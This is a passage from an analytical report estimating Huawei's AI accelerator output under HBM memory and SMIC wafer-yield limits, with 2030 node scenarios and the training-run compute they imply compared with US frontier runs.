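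Prices also suggest that memory is the scarcer input for Huawei's best chips. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The 950PR costs a little over 80,000 yuan. Both chips use the same logic dies, so a shortage of logic should raise both prices by about the same amount. The gap of roughly 170,000 yuan ($25,000) mostly reflects the cost of the memory and what buyers will pay for its speed. At the broker's price, the four HBM stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000.

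But the 950PR's price has also risen by about a third since January. If Epoch AI is right that the chip contains no HBM, an HBM shortage can't be the direct cause. Wafers, packaging or ordinary memory may be short as well, or buyers may be turning to the 950PR because they can't get the 950DT. Most plausibly, HBM limits Huawei's 950DT, while wafers may limit the 950PR and smaller designers' chips.

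Huawei's inventories would be the most direct evidence of whether memory or wafers limit its accelerator output. A stock of tested logic dies waiting for HBM would mean that memory is the limit, while a stock of HBM waiting for logic dies would mean that wafers are. The next best evidence would be the number of N+3 wafers SMIC starts for Huawei each month. A number well above 4,500 would suggest that memory is the limit, provided that yield is near 35%. If Huawei received a large batch of HBM and shipped more accelerators a few months later without using more wafers, memory must have been the limit.

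Wafer prices are a less reliable guide. SMIC may ration its capacity by queue, long-term contract or government priority, so a modest price doesn't mean wafers are plentiful. SMIC and Huawei publish neither inventories nor wafer starts by customer, so outsiders have to rely on the prices of finished chips, delivery times and the mix of versions Huawei sells.

### How the main projections were made

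Epoch AI's projections to 2028 start with memory wafers. They use SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it. It adds a smaller supplier, XMC, with a tenth of CXMT's output, all of it for Huawei. It then subtracts losses, converts the HBM into accelerators according to Huawei's roadmap and multiplies the number of accelerators by each chip's computing rate.

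The result is just under 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, Huawei's output would equal 2.8 million H100s. The model has no term for logic-die yield because it assumes that SMIC can supply as many dies as the memory requires.

Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calls this optimistic, and some analysts expect a total of 1.4 million. The estimate also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications are unknown.

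Patel and colleagues compared logic and memory supply directly in September 2025. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought SMIC's logic could support more than 5 million if HBM were unlimited. They describe their yield assumption as conservative but don't state it in the text.

According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan expects Chinese fabs to make the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 square millimetres each for Huawei in 2026, up from 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025. For Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, it expects 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. Each Huawei 910C accelerator needs two dies, so the 2026 Huawei forecast is enough for about 400,000 to 425,000 of them, before packaging losses. Tom's Hardware instead treats the number of dies as close to the number of accelerators.

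The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, collected other analysts' forecasts to estimate the effect of selling Nvidia chips to China. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. The low figure comes from SemiAnalysis and the high one from Bloomberg. IFP counts a B300, an Nvidia flagship, as about 3.8 H100s.

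| Projection | Year | Huawei's output in H100e | Node assumed | Logic yield assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, limited by HBM | 2026 | 0.20–0.24 million | SMIC 7nm-class | "Conservative", no figure |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 2026 | Over 4 million | SMIC 7nm-class | "Conservative", no figure |
| JPMorgan, from Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 0.32–0.34 million | SMIC 7nm-class | Not reported |
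| IFP | 2026 | 0.23–0.61 million | 7nm | 5–20% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 0.88 million | Mostly N+3 | None needed |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million | Mostly N+3 | None needed |
| Epoch AI, optimistic memory growth | 2030 | 12–18 million | 5nm-class | None needed |

The rows for Patel and colleagues and for JPMorgan use 0.79 H100e per 910C. IFP takes its yields from outside reports, and they affect its comparison of US and Chinese chipmaking capacity but not its range for Huawei's output.

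Epoch AI's total for 2026 is far above the 2025 forecasts, but the forecasts for Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expected it to support 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI expects 240,000. The totals differ mainly because Huawei redesigned its product. Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million units are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory, a type Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

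Epoch AI and IFP both rely on SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, so an error in those forecasts would affect all three. Their agreement on HBM is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

Even at IFP's low yields, the supply of logic dies might not limit accelerator output. At a 12.5% yield, the midpoint of IFP's range, a wafer has about 10 good 910C dies, so 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.2 million accelerators a year. IFP estimates that Chinese HBM could support only 275,000. Logic dies would become the limit if yield were 5% and SMIC gave Ascend just 5,000 wafers a month, enough for 120,000 accelerators a year.

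### What a better node adds under each limit

When the supply of logic dies limits output, every improvement in the fab raises output directly. In the example of 20,000 wafers a month, raising good dies per wafer from 50 to 60 would add 20% to total computing power, as would making 20% more wafers.

When memory is the limit, total computing power depends on how much computing power each gigabyte supports. Epoch AI expects 240,000 Ascend 950DTs to use Chinese HBM. With 96 gigabytes each, they would total 120,000 H100e. Doubling the yield of their logic dies would make the chips cheaper but wouldn't increase their number. Moving the dies to N+4, which is about 22% denser, would raise the total to roughly 150,000 H100e if Huawei used all the extra transistors for computing.

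Huawei can also raise this ratio on its existing node by giving each chip less memory or more logic. A package with four logic dies instead of two would have twice the computing rate per gigabyte. A good yield is therefore still useful when memory is short, because it provides spare dies. But a package can use only a limited number of dies, and using all the good ones from 20,000 wafers a month would require putting 40 in each of the 240,000 packages. Much of that logic would sit idle while the chip waited for data, though a count in H100e would include it in full.

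| Chip | H100e | Memory (GB) | H100e per 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 128 | 6.2 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 0.5 | 96 | 5.3 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 0.5 | 144 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | 1.0 | 288 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 980, as Epoch AI assumes | 4.0 | 384 | 10.5 |

According to the specifications that CFi.CN reports, the 960DT will be twice as fast as the 950DT but have two to three times as much memory. If Huawei replaced the lower-memory 950DT with the 960DT while memory was still the limit, the same supply of HBM would support a third less computing power. The 960DT's main advantage is its bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, up from 4.

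Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 depends on reversing this trend. Epoch assumes that the Ascend 980 will have three times the 960DT's computing rate per gigabyte of memory, and it describes both the chip's computing rate and its memory size as highly uncertain. If the ratio stayed at the 960DT's level, the same memory would support 4 to 6 million H100e instead of 12 to 18 million.

A higher ratio needs more logic silicon, so each memory-based projection should also be checked against SMIC's wafer output. The next table shows how many wafers a month Huawei would need in each case, assuming that a fifth of packages fail and that computing power rises only with the number of transistors. The example uses 50 good dies per wafer, and 72 corresponds to a yield of 50%.

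| Case | H100e | Wafers a month, 50 good dies | Wafers a month, 72 good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2026, all Ascend 950s | 0.54 million | 4,500 | 3,100 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 8,300 | 5,800 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | 92,000 | 64,000 |
| 2030, optimistic memory growth | 12–18 million | 82,000–123,000 | 57,000–85,000 |

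The 2028 estimate based on Chinese HBM requires less than a tenth of the 100,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC would have if its capacity kept growing at the pace SemiAnalysis gives, so wafer supply would not limit it. Epoch AI's smuggling scenario is much harder to support, because Huawei would need most of SMIC's advanced wafers to use the smuggled memory, and Epoch AI calls that much smuggling implausible.

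The 2030 range is also doubtful. Huawei alone would need between about half and all of China's advanced capacity, which the central estimate puts at 120,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and rival AI chips would need additional wafers. Better chip design could reduce the number of wafers needed, since Huawei may get more computing from each transistor. Without such gains, if Chinese memory supply grows rapidly, SMIC's yield and wafer capacity would limit output by 2030.

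## What different node assumptions imply for chip output and training runs in 2029–2030

Four scenarios show how much the choice of process node changes China's output. They hold chip design fixed: every accelerator is an Ascend 950 with two dies of 400 square millimetres and 96 gigabytes of HBM, worth 0.5 H100e. A wafer holds 143 such dies. With a packaging yield of 90%, logic-limited output is:

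**H100e per year = AI wafers per month × 12 × 143 × exp(−4 × D0) × relative density × 0.9 ÷ 2 × 0.5**

The constants multiply to 386. With 50,000 AI wafers a month, a defect density (D0) of 0.26 and N+3's transistor density, output is about 6.8 million H100e a year. Halving D0 raises output to 11.5 million. With 25,000 wafers a month and a D0 of 0.40, output is 1.9 million. The die count and computing rate come from published specifications, but the 90% is illustrative. Epoch AI assumes 80%, which would lower every logic-limited figure by 11%.

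### Four scenarios for 2030

SMIC and its packaging partners take about eight months to turn a wafer into an accelerator, so most chips finished in 2030 depend on capacity in late 2029. In the table, S marks a value taken or calculated from published figures, and I marks an illustrative one.

| Input | Stalled | Imported DUV | Chinese DUV | Early EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wafers per month | 25,000 (I) | 60,000 (I) | 100,000 (I) | 60,000 (I) |
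| D0 per cm² | 0.40 (I) | 0.17 (I) | 0.20 (I) | 0.17, but 0.12 on EUV wafers (I) |
| Density relative to N+3 | 1.0 (S) | 1.1 (I) | 1.1 (I) | 1.1 (I) |
| Usable HBM, billion GB | 0.44 (I) | 1.54 (S) | 2.2 (S) | 1.54 (S) |

In the Stalled scenario, ASML stops servicing its scanners in China, perhaps because of the MATCH Act, and N+4 never reaches production. Total advanced capacity stays at 60,000 wafers a month, and AI chips get about 40% of it. With a defect density (D0) of 0.40, only 20% of Ascend 950 dies work. At the same D0, the larger die of the 910C would yield 7%, which is within the 5% to 20% range of yields that IFP collected for Ascend chips. TechInsights' doubts about large dies on N+3 also support this scenario.

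In the central scenario, Imported DUV, SMIC keeps its ASML machines in good order and makes half of its AI wafers on N+3 and half on N+4. The 60,000 AI wafers are half of the central estimate of 120,000 for China's advanced capacity. This is a modest increase in share, since in 2025 Patel and colleagues allocated at most 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 wafers, or 44%, to Ascend. A D0 of 0.17 gives a die yield of 51%. index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips* reports that the bank expects yield to reach around 50%, but this is weak support because the article is second-hand and gives no die size.

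The Chinese DUV scenario adds domestic immersion scanners to the imported fleet. Aishengna, the state-owned scanner maker, had delivered its first five machines by late July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). If it built 20 a year from 2027 to 2029 and fabs qualified all of them, the machines could support roughly 105,000 more N+4 wafers a month. In this scenario, total capacity rises by only 80,000 wafers a month, to 200,000, because other equipment would probably run short. D0 is slightly worse than in the central case because SMIC would have to align patterns from two makers' machines. AI Futures Project doesn't expect Chinese scanners to print 7nm-class chips at scale until the mid-2030s, so this scenario requires progress several years faster than ASML's.

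The Early EUV scenario starts from the central case and assumes that Beijing meets its target of working EUV chips in 2028. Making a working chip on a prototype would not raise output by itself, so the scenario also assumes that a fab has five production machines running by late 2029. These machines process 15,500 of the 60,000 AI wafers, all on N+4, with fewer defects. The probability of any EUV production before 2031 is perhaps 5%, and this scenario is less likely than that.

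### How much memory each scenario has

The HBM figures come from Epoch AI's optimistic estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e for Huawei in 2030. Epoch AI assumes that each Ascend 980 is worth about 4 H100e and carries 384 gigabytes of HBM, so the estimate implies 3 to 4.5 million chips and, at the midpoint, about 1.4 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM output in 2028. If Huawei gets the same share of all Chinese HBM in 2030, the national total is about 2.2 billion gigabytes.

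The Chinese DUV scenario uses this figure, which depends on Chinese memory makers starting 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. The two middle cases, Imported DUV and Early EUV, use the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, which reduces HBM by 30%. Both totals require very fast growth. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a Citrini Research model that puts CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, at about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. According to the same research, the government is pressing CXMT to share its technology with three smaller firms. One of them, Swaysure, has finished a building for another 140,000 wafers a month.

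In the Stalled scenario, HBM stays at the level that Epoch AI's projection implies for 2028. Memory makers also use ASML scanners, and Tom's Hardware lists CXMT among the companies that the original bill would have cut off from servicing. A servicing ban could therefore lower both ceilings.

### Output before and after the memory limit

| Million H100e in 2030 | Stalled | Imported DUV | Chinese DUV | Early EUV |
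|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-limited | 1.9 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Memory-limited | 2.3 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Output, the lower of the two | 1.9 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Output if each GB supports twice the computing | 1.9 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 13.7 |

The memory limit narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scenarios from a factor of ten to a factor of 6.5. Under that limit, early EUV adds no output, because China would have enough memory for only 8.8 million H100e in either of the middle cases. The extra dies from EUV could not be used until more HBM was available.

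Memory is a tighter limit in 2029. If HBM supply grows by the same ratio in 2029 as in 2030, the central case has enough memory for about 4.3 million H100e that year, while SMIC could make enough wafers for nearly 10 million. Success with N+4, Chinese scanners or EUV in 2029 would therefore add little to that year's chip output unless memory supply also grew faster than expected.

Huawei could partly get around the limit by putting surplus dies in chips with slower memory, as it does with the 950PR. In the central case, the surplus in 2030 would amount to about 4 million H100e. Chips with slower memory are useful for the compute-heavy stage of running a model, when it reads the user's input, but are less suitable for generating the response or for training. Epoch AI sees no plan to use slower memory in Huawei's published specifications for chips through 2029, but notes that a severe shortage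 could change the roadmap.

Chip design will also change. The bottom row of the table shows the result if Huawei put more logic dies in each package to reach the ratio of computing to memory that Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 980, about twice that of the 96-gigabyte 950DT. The limit that memory sets on output would double, and SMIC's wafers and yield would limit output in every scenario.

### Which assumptions move the answer most

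The next table changes one input at a time. The middle columns start from the 6.8 million H100e in the first example and leave out the memory limit. The last column starts from the Imported DUV scenario and includes the limit.

| Input | Range | Logic-limited output, million H100e | Factor | Factor with memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wafers per month | 25,000 to 100,000 | 3.4–13.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
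| D0 | 0.40 to 0.13 | 3.9–11.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Computing per transistor | 1 to 2.7 times the Ascend 950's | 6.8–18 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Density | N+3 to N+4 | 6.8–8.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Packaging yield | 80% to 95% | 6.1–7.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| EUV before 2031 | None to five machines | 6.8–7.3 | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| Usable HBM, billion GB | 0.44 to 2.2 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

As long as logic production is the limit, chip output depends most on the number of wafers, then on yield. Moving from N+3 to N+4 matters much less, although it gets far more attention, and it could even lower output if defect density (D0) rose slightly.

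How much yield affects output depends partly on how defects are spread across the wafer. If they cluster (α = 2 in the formula used earlier), lowering D0 from 0.40 to 0.13 doubles output, whereas under the Poisson formula it nearly triples output. At a D0 of 0.40, the clustered formula gives 53% more working dies than the Poisson formula. The choice between these formulas can therefore change the output estimate more than the choice between N+3 and N+4.

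Once memory limits output, HBM supply determines how many packages can be made. In the Imported DUV scenario, producing more than about 41,000 AI wafers a month or reducing D0 below 0.26 would not increase output. Higher transistor density would still have its full effect because it raises the computing rate of each package.

The range for computing per transistor comes from comparing the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300. At four-bit precision the B300 is 6.75 times as fast. It has about twice the logic area, and its process is roughly 25% denser, which together account for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from better circuit design, a higher clock speed, a larger power budget and more area devoted to four-bit arithmetic. Huawei couldn't achieve all of that improvement on SMIC's process, since clock speed and power depend partly on the transistors. But even a third of the possible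 improvement would add more computing power than moving to N+4.

*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters and plans new chips every year through 2029. A forecaster who assumes chip designs stay the same will therefore probably underestimate output in 2030, unless Huawei's faster chips need proportionally more silicon.

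### From accelerators to training FLOP

The size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer can use at once and for how long:

**training FLOP = H100e in the run × 989 × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds**

The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. One million H100e running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, meaning 35% of this peak rate, would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation assumes that the Ascend's 16-bit rate is half its eight-bit rate, as the H100's is.

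The training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, provides a check on the 35% utilisation figure. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* reports that the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used 16,384 H100s for 2,142 hours at about 40% utilisation. But at 40% for the whole period, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the average was closer to 30%, perhaps because the 40% excludes interruptions.

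An Ascend cluster would probably do worse. Blablová and Rahman cite a DeepSeek test in which the Ascend 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance. They take 60% of the H100's peak rate and conclude that the 910C ran at about 80% of its own peak. But if DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the calculation should start from the 700 to 750 trillion operations a second that the H100 achieves in practice. The 910C would then have reached about 58% of its peak, compared with 73% for the H100. Adjusting Llama's 40% for that difference gives 32%, before accounting for any problems with Huawei's software or network.

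Large Ascend clusters may be hard to use efficiently. Blablová and Rahman describe utilisation in big Huawei clusters as historically poor, and Huawei's own disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers but couldn't complete a run. A run with one million H100e would need 2 million Ascend 950s, or about 240 of the 8,192-chip systems that Huawei plans to ship. Nobody has run Ascends at close to that scale, so 35% utilisation is more a target than an observed result.

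### What one developer could use

A training run can use chips from several years of production, but one developer has only some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. China's chips are probably more scattered, because dozens of developers compete for them. Those developers also use many of their chips to run existing models. If the largest developer has 20% of the national stock and puts half of its chips into one run, the run uses 10% of the national stock.

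The following table uses that share. It counts 2 million H100e from 2026 and 2027 combined, then adds each scenario's output from 2028 onwards. It allows six months between the end of a year's production and the start of a training run for data centres to install the chips. It excludes chips made before 2026 and imported Nvidia chips, and assumes that the chips it counts don't wear out.

| Scenario | Stock at end of 2029, million H100e | Run in mid-2029, FLOP | Run in mid-2030, FLOP | Run in mid-2031, FLOP |
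|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 5.9 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Imported DUV | 8.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Chinese DUV | 9.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Early EUV | 8.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

Chip output in 2030 varies by a factor of 6.5 across the scenarios, but the largest training run in mid-2030 varies by a factor of only 1.6, because accumulated chip stock and installation delays reduce the effect of the node. Most of what happens at SMIC in 2030 would affect training runs in 2031 or later.

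Several other assumptions matter more than the choice of scenario. Each row below changes one of them in the Imported DUV case for mid-2030.

| Assumption | Range | Training FLOP, × 10²⁷ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national stock in one run | 3% to 30% | 0.7–6.9 | 10 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 40% | 1.3–2.6 | 2 |
| Length of the run | 90 to 180 days | 2.3–4.6 | 2 |
| Precision | 16-bit to eight-bit | 2.3–4.6 | Up to 2 |
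| Scenario | Stalled to Chinese DUV | 1.6–2.5 | 1.6 |
| Time to install chips | 12 months to 6 months | 1.7–2.3 | 1.3 |

The share of chips used for a single training run is the only one of these factors that the Chinese government could change quickly. If it pooled chips from several companies for one project, the run could be three times as large without any extra wafers. That would leave fewer chips for running models and for other developers' research.

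The H100 and the Ascend 950 have twice the peak rate in eight-bit arithmetic that they have in 16-bit. The 910C doesn't support eight-bit arithmetic natively, so older chips would gain less. Developers also keep some steps at higher precision, and an eight-bit operation doesn't necessarily improve a model as much as a 16-bit one. A fair comparison between two training runs has to use the same precision for both.

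Chips made on a less efficient node also use more power per operation. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the 910C uses about 920 watts per H100e at 16-bit precision, the H100 uses 700 and the B300 about 475. If cooling, networking and other equipment add 50% to the chips' power use, the central run of 0.86 million H100e would need 1.2 gigawatts with chips like the 910C and 0.6 with B300s. The gap may be wider for complete servers. According to IFP, Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times the performance per watt of Huawei's 384-chip system. IFP also notes that China has several times as much generating capacity as the United States, so power is more likely to raise the cost of a run than to prevent it.

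### Compared with the largest US runs

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if power use keeps growing at current rates. One gigawatt could power about 560,000 B300s, or 1.4 million H100e, with the same allowance for cooling and other equipment. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, 4 to 16 gigawatts would give 1.5 to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the chips of 2030 are twice as efficient as the B300, the range becomes 3 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁹. These runs would be about 7 to 50 times as large as China's in the central case.

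*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly cites experts who expect a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. Two million B300s would give about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute as possible by 2030. GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run that size would take 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the settings used here, 16 gigawatts of B300s would need about eight years to perform that many operations. The two figures could be reconciled only with much more efficient chips, lower precision and a longer run. The power estimate is therefore the safer comparison, and the 100,000-fold figure is better read as a technical upper bound.

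No scenario for SMIC's node closes the gap with the US by 2030. Even a training run using China's entire stock of 8.6 million H100e would reach only 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in the lower half of the range for US runs on B300s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so an American developer with a tenth of that year's chips could match that run.

### Errors that spoil these projections

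Several mistakes can change a result by more than a whole node generation:

- Counting capacity as output. If all 120,000 advanced wafers a month in the central case went to AI, logic-limited output would double, but phones need some of them. James' company-wide utilisation figure doesn't show how busy SMIC's 7nm-class lines are.
- Double-counting yield. In the example of 50,000 wafers, multiplying the number of good dies by the 35% yield again would cut 6.8 million H100e to 2.4 million. The same thing happens on the memory side when a forecaster subtracts packaging losses from an HBM figure that already excludes them.
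- Dating volume production from a first chip. With ASML's EUV machines, the two came 11 years apart.
- Treating a target as a forecast. Nikkei Asia's source for the 2030 goal implies about 600,000 advanced wafers a month in China. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, expected 1.4 million for the entire world in 2028.
- Counting dies as accelerators, which doubles output for a two-die chip.
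- Mixing precisions. Dividing the Ascend 950's four-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate makes the chip look like two H100s instead of half of one.
- Using different chips for the two limits. Comparing Epoch AI's 2030 estimate, which assumes the Ascend 980, with wafer output calculated for the Ascend 950 would hide most of the memory shortage in the central case.
- Combining extreme values as if they were independent. The best values for wafers, D0 and density give 14 times the output of the worst. But a harder node tends to raise D0, and a loss of servicing would reduce both wafers and yield.
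- Treating modelled output as observed output. IFP warned in October 2025 that projections for Huawei generally rest on models of manufacturing capacity. At that time, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found logic dies from TSMC.
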